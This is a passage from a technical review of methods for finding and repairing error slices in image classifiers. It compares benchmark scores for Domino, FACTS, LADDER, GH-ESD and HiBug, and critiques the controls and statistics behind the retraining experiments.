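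For GESD, experts started from real errors, so they could include cases that a language model might not expect, such as surfboards on land. This is better than planting only familiar biases. But they wrote each failure as a hypothesis in ordinary language, so GESD leaves out any failure they could see but not put into words. Clustering should have the largest advantage on those failures.

Eyuboglu and colleagues handled errors outside the known slices more realistically than the Apple team, which removed them. A trained model may have weaknesses besides the planted one, and a method shouldn't be penalized for finding them. Eyuboglu's team therefore added test cases with simulated predictions, in which errors outside the known slices are random, so a method still has to distinguish a pattern from scattered mistakes.

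### Waterbirds, CelebA and NICO++

Clustering does much better on image classification, the task Domino and FACTS were made for. The table shows the Apple team's reported precision at 10 on three datasets. The team used NICO++ to tie certain subjects to certain settings, and the three NICO++ scores are for associations of 75%, 90% and 95% in the training data. ViG-FACTS is a 2024 version of FACTS that adds visual grounding.

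| | Domino | FACTS | ViG-FACTS | LADDER | GH-ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| CelebA | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| NICO++ 75% | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| NICO++ 90% | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| NICO++ 95% | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.69 |

The Waterbirds dataset no longer separates the best methods. It has two known error slices, waterbirds on land and land birds on water, so a single run depends on 20 images, and four of the five methods get all of them right.

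NICO++ is a harder and more informative dataset. GH-ESD leads FACTS by six to eight points. It leads ViG-FACTS by four points at two of the three settings and trails it by one point at the other. Domino and FACTS both use clustering, yet the gap between them is several times larger than the gap between FACTS and GH-ESD, so on this dataset the choice of clustering method matters more than the choice between clustering and testing hypotheses.

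GH-ESD also had an advantage, because its prompt named all six of the settings that define the slices in NICO++. FACTS works from images, labels and a model's behaviour, without a written list of settings. It still came within eight points of GH-ESD, which is a good result for clustering.

The team ran GH-ESD itself and copied the other scores in the table from the original papers, except for LADDER on NICO++, which nobody had tested before. The methods may therefore have examined different trained models, so a small difference between two scores could come from the models instead of the methods.

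### LADDER's wins and losses

Results for LADDER, which chooses text by comparing correct and misclassified images, show how much these differences can matter. In their own experiments on six datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA, Ghosh and colleagues found that LADDER beat both Domino and FACTS, and they report an improvement of about 50% on medical images. In the Apple team's table, however, LADDER scores below FACTS on every dataset and below Domino on Waterbirds and CelebA.

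Both sets of results can be correct. If the Apple team copied LADDER's 0.86 on Waterbirds from Ghosh and colleagues, then Domino and FACTS must have scored below 0.86 in that paper, although the table lists both at 1.00, taken from other papers. The scores probably differ because the tested models differed. Ghosh and colleagues trained theirs in the ordinary way, whereas FACTS gets its best results from a model with an exaggerated bias. The same discovery method can score well or poorly depending on how strongly the model follows the misleading correlation.

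The rerun on NICO++ was slanted the other way, because the Apple team trained the models by the procedure from FACTS, trying several strengths of the weight penalty to amplify the correlations. LADDER doesn't need such training, which its developers present as an advantage. Its score of 0.32 at the weakest association could reflect a real difficulty with subtle biases, or it could mean that the team ran LADDER under unfamiliar conditions without adjusting its settings.

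LADDER's large advantage on medical images could also be due to the text it was given. Its language model received sentences from radiology reports or templates, whereas Domino and FACTS form their clusters without them. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of having expert text. A hospital that has reports has good reason to use them, but a developer without any can't expect the same gain.

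### A fair test of unforeseen causes

These results don't settle whether clustering finds causes that a language model wouldn't propose, because people had already named the causes of nearly all the known slices. A test of this could plant one set of expected causes, such as darkness or a partly hidden object, and one set of unexpected causes, such as a pale arc from a scratched lens, a faint stripe from a faulty sensor, or a sticker that one site puts on its equipment.

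The researchers would need to check which causes are unexpected. They could prompt several language models for attributes many times, giving them only the task description, and move any planted cause that appeared in the replies to the expected set. New artificial marks would be safer choices for unexpected causes than well-known biases, because a language model's training data may describe those biases.

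The rest of the test could then work as follows:

1. Train each model so that it fails on images with the planted cause, and confirm this by adding the cause to matched images and removing it.
2. Leave the model's other errors in place, or scatter simulated errors at random.
3. Give every method the same model, images and background information, and let each report the same number of slices, such as 20.
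4. Score separately whether a slice contains the right images and whether its description identifies the cause.
5. Show the slices to people who don't know the planted cause or which method produced them, and record whether they work it out and how long they take.

Scoring the images and the explanation separately would prevent two common mistakes. A cluster of photographs from a scratched camera would get credit for its images even if it was named "street corner". A hypothesis about blurred people that happened to select people in cars would get credit for its images but not for its explanation.

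The test would also need enough unexpected causes to distinguish the methods. If one method finds 30% of them and another finds 60%, detecting that difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 42 causes per method when each method works on different problems. Running both methods on the same problems usually reduces the number. GESD's detection set has 21 failures, which would often be too few.

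None of these comparisons meets the conditions. Ghosh and colleagues came close to the right kind of cause by placing coloured boxes in bird photographs, but they planted only one relation and supplied captions that described the boxes. Domino's benchmark can already plant hundreds of failures and scatter the other errors at random. To meet the conditions, its hidden groups would have to be based on something other than class names and metadata, since a language model is likely to suggest those kinds of words.

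## Retraining on the slices found

A developer who has found an error slice usually wants to fix it, most often by retraining the model on more images of the same kind. When the slice has a name, the developer knows which images to look for. The tagger can assign attribute values to a pool of unlabelled images, and people then need to label only those that fall in the error slices.

### How HiBug divides a labelling budget

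Chen and colleagues choose new training images for HiBug as follows:

1. Tag every image in the pool and assign it to its slice.
2. Rank the slices by their error rate on the validation set.
3. Go down the ranking until the slices so far contain at least 90% of all validation errors.
4. Divide the labelling budget among those slices in proportion to their number of errors.
5. Within each slice, label the images about which the model is least confident.

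They then retrain the model on its original training set plus the new images.

Suppose a helmet classifier errs on 110 of 1,000 validation photographs. The developer can afford to label 1,000 photographs from a pool of 10,000 with the same mix of conditions. (The numbers are invented.)

| Slice | Validation photographs | Errors | Error rate | In the pool | Labelled by HiBug's rule | Labelled at random |
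|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hood, night | 50 | 20 | 40% | 500 | 200 | 50 |
| Hood, daylight | 100 | 30 | 30% | 1,000 | 300 | 100 |
| No hood, night | 250 | 50 | 20% | 2,500 | 500 | 250 |
| No hood, daylight | 600 | 10 | 2% | 6,000 | 0 | 600 |

The first three slices contain 100 errors, just over the 99 needed, so the fourth gets no share. The worst slice gets the smallest of the three shares because it is rare, but the developer still labels 40% of its photographs in the pool, compared with 20% for "no hood, night". Even without the fifth step, the model would be wrong on about 270 of the 1,000 chosen photographs, compared with 110 if they were chosen at random.

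The rule works less well when the problem is a misleading correlation. HiBug's slices aren't defined by the correct label, which is unknown for images in the pool. To correct a lipstick classifier that relies on gender, a developer needs photographs of men with lipstick and women without it. If one man in a hundred wears lipstick, 1,000 photographs from the "male" slices would include about ten men with lipstick. The other 990 would fit the pattern the model already relies on.

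### Results for HiBug and HiBug2

Chen and colleagues compared HiBug's selection with random selection and with coreset, an established method that picks varied images to represent the whole pool. The table shows error rates on separate test images.

| Task | Images added | Before | Random | Coreset | HiBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipstick, pretrained model | 8,000 | 9.0% | 8.2% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
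| Lipstick, trained from scratch | 8,000 | 9.3% | 8.9% | 8.9% | 8.3% |
| Retail products | 500 | 22.2% | 9.6% | 7.8% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet10 | 1,000 | 12.7% | 10.8% | 10.3% | 9.8% |

For retail products, retraining on HiBug's selection cut the error rate from 22.2% to 6.0%, but random selection achieved more than three-quarters of that reduction. The 500 new photographs were less than 1% of the 54,000 in the training set. Since so few random photographs could halve the error rate, the original training set must have differed from the test set in some general way. The benefit of HiBug's selection is the 3.6 points it gained over random selection, or the 1.8 points it gained over coreset.

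The pretrained lipstick model made 110 fewer errors on 10,000 test photographs with HiBug's selection than with random selection, a difference of about three standard errors. On ImageNet10, HiBug's selection led to ten fewer errors than coreset on 2,000 photographs, a difference that could easily be chance.

Some of HiBug's advantage may come from the fifth step, labelling the images about which the model is least confident. This is a common technique that doesn't require slices, and Chen and colleagues did not test it alone.

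HiBug2 selects images from the worst-performing slices first, with no confidence step. Chen and colleagues applied the same rule to HiBug's slices, so the comparison tests the slices themselves. The scores below are accuracy for classification and average precision for the other two tasks, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Images added | Before | Random | HiBug | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
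| Classifying bears | 500 | 0.780 | 0.817 | 0.832 | 0.839 |
| Pose estimation | about 1,240 | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.831 | 0.839 |
| Object detection | 500 | 0.651 | 0.655 | 0.673 | 0.683 |

The classification test set had only 250 photographs, so HiBug2's lead over HiBug is fewer than two photographs, and its lead over random selection is five or six. Averaging five runs reduces the effect of chance in training, but not the uncertainty from such a small test set. Object detection provides the best evidence that the choice of images mattered, because random images barely improved the score, while HiBug2's images raised it by 0.032.

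### Repairing a single slice

The earlier experiment with 20 new photographs of sitting white teddy bears suggested that fixing one error slice can affect others. Chen and colleagues trained the classifier on these photographs for 20 more epochs (passes through the data), and their full results also cover slices that share neither the colour nor the pose.

| Validation images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
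|---|---|---|
| Sitting white teddy bears | 0.500 | 0.875 |
| Slices that share only the colour or only the pose | 0.840 | 0.862 |
| Slices that share neither | 0.829 | 0.791 |

The improvement on the slice itself is large, but the slice may be small. HiBug2 requires at least ten images per slice, and the smallest such slice that fits both percentages has 16 images, with eight correct before retraining and 14 after.

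Accuracy rose on the overlapping slices and fell on the rest, as one would expect if slices that share a value also share a weakness. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on the new photographs.

The classifier may instead have simply learned to answer "teddy bear" more often, because that was the correct answer for all 20 new photographs. This would improve its accuracy on teddy bears of any colour or pose and reduce it on real bears. If the overlapping slices contained more teddy bears than the other slices, the table would look the same even without a shared weakness. Training another copy on 20 brown, standing teddy bears would help tell the two explanations apart.

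The overlapping group also started at 84% accuracy, above the classifier's overall accuracy, so few of its images can have come from slices that were 20 points worse than average. The repair may have made the classifier worse overall. Ignoring the small repaired slice, overall accuracy would rise only if the overlapping group held more than about 63% of the remaining images.

### Reweighting the bicycles

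*GH-ESD* describes a repair that adds no images for the slice. The Apple team scored how well the description "bicycle partially occluded by a person" fitted the objects in 3,252 training photographs that contained bicycles. They then fine-tuned a detector on these photographs with a version of GroupDRO, a training method that gives more weight to groups with high loss. They grouped the objects by class and by whether the photograph probably contained a partly hidden bicycle.

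Average precision for bicycles, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 27.20 to 33.59. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of photographs raised it to only 28.58. The results varied little over three repetitions, so random variation in training doesn't explain the gap.

But the slice was not the only difference. The GroupDRO run used a learning rate five times as high, so each training step changed the detector more. It also started with equal weights for all groups, which increases the influence of rare groups whether or not the detector does badly on them. After each step, the weight of a group with loss *L* was multiplied by

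*exp(0.00001 · L)*.

Ten epochs in batches of 16 come to about 2,000 steps. If one group's loss stayed one unit above another's throughout, its weight relative to the other's would rise by only about 2%. The detector's errors therefore had almost no effect on the weights, and the gain must come mainly from the equal starting weights, the learning rate or both. A fair comparison would keep the new settings and assign the "partly hidden bicycle" label to photographs at random. The team's results are for bicycles in general, so they don't show whether detection of the partly hidden ones improved.

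For classification, the team retrained models on the slices from four discovery methods and compared accuracy on the worst group. On Waterbirds, the averages ranged from 88.9% to 90.4%, which is within the variation between runs. On CelebA, GH-ESD reached 88.2%, LADDER 87.8%, Domino 82.7% and FACTS 60.0%. Domino and FACTS have the same published precision at 10 on CelebA, so that metric may be a poor guide to how useful a slice is for repair. LADDER's result is less comparable because it came from a different retraining procedure.

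### Generating the missing images

When the pool has too few images of a rare slice, a developer can generate some. Chen and colleagues tried this for ImageNet10 by putting the attribute values of the worst slices into prompts for an image generator. With 10,000 generated images, the error rate fell from 12.7% to 8.0%. Prompts with only the class name reduced it to 8.8%, so the attributes contributed 0.8 of the 4.7 points.

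Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFix*, reran this method on the lipstick task and found almost no benefit from the attributes. Accuracy rose from 90.68% to 90.93% at best with either kind of prompt. Their own method edits real training photographs, for example by changing the hair colour while keeping the outlines and the correct answer. They used one of two vision-language models to discard failed edits. This method raised accuracy to as much as 91.71%, but they measured it on the validation set they had used to find the slices.

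In a comparison on a classifier based on CLIP, yellow hair and red hair were both rare in the data, but only yellow hair counted as an error slice. Adding yellow-haired faces raised accuracy on yellow hair by 5.14%, while adding red-haired faces lowered accuracy on red hair by 0.81%. Adding images of a rare attribute therefore doesn't always improve accuracy on it.

The result is weaker than it looks, because a slice counted as an error slice if its accuracy was just one percentage point below average. Some slices will fall that low by chance, and retraining the model on anything, even the original data, would tend to raise their accuracy. The same problem affects Xu and colleagues' report that one repair cut the number of error slices from ten to four. Retraining several times on the original data alone would show how much the count changes by chance.

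### What a successful repair proves

If retraining on images from the slices improves a model more than retraining on randomly selected images, the slices are useful for choosing training data. The attribute in a slice's name may still not be what caused the errors, because images from an error slice are harder than average, and training on hard images may improve a model regardless of why they are hard.

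Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a large image classifier on 600 images from 30 topics on which AdaVision's users had found failures, such as bananas on kitchen counters. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on 600 ordinary images of the same six classes.

| Test images | Before | Ordinary images | Images from failure topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images of the 30 topics | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
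| 12 other topics with many failures | 61.0% | 65.6% | 74.7% |
| 19 contrasting topics | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| ImageNet | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |

The contrasting topics add a check that the teddy bear experiment lacked. The classifier had mistaken bananas on kitchen counters for microwaves, so Gao and colleagues tested it on real microwaves in kitchens. Accuracy on such topics didn't fall, so the classifier had not just learned to predict "banana" more often.

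Retraining on images from failure topics beat retraining on ordinary images by 8.7 points on the topics shown and by 9.1 points on the 12 other topics. The first gain is a larger share of the remaining errors (half, compared with about a quarter), so there was some benefit specific to the topics shown. But much of the improvement extended to topics that were not in the new training images. Some of these were similar to topics that were, as "lemon on waffle" is to "lemon on pancake with condensed milk or honey". Training on unusual pictures of a class may also help with other unusual pictures of it.

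To tell whether retraining helped because of the attribute or because the added images were hard, a developer needs a control set of equally hard images chosen without regard to the attribute. For each hooded cyclist added to the training set, the control set would include a cyclist with the same correct answer and about the same loss under the original model, whatever the cyclist was wearing. The developer would retrain a copy of the model on each set, repeat this several times, and test all the copies on new photographs of hooded cyclists. If the copies trained on hooded cyclists did no better than the controls, the attribute had only helped the developer find hard images. None of the repairs described here included this control.

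Even if adding photographs from a slice works clearly better than adding the control set, the slice's attribute may not be the cause of the errors, because it may only tend to occur alongside the real cause. In the example of the scratched traffic camera, about 19% of the photographs with a building behind the cyclist came from that camera, compared with 5% of all photographs. Adding 1,000 photographs from the "building" slice would therefore add about 190 with the scratch, and the model could learn to ignore the scratch. Accuracy on the slice would rise, which would seem to confirm that buildings were the problem. If another camera in open country were later scratched in the same way, a developer who believed that explanation would have no reason to check that camera.
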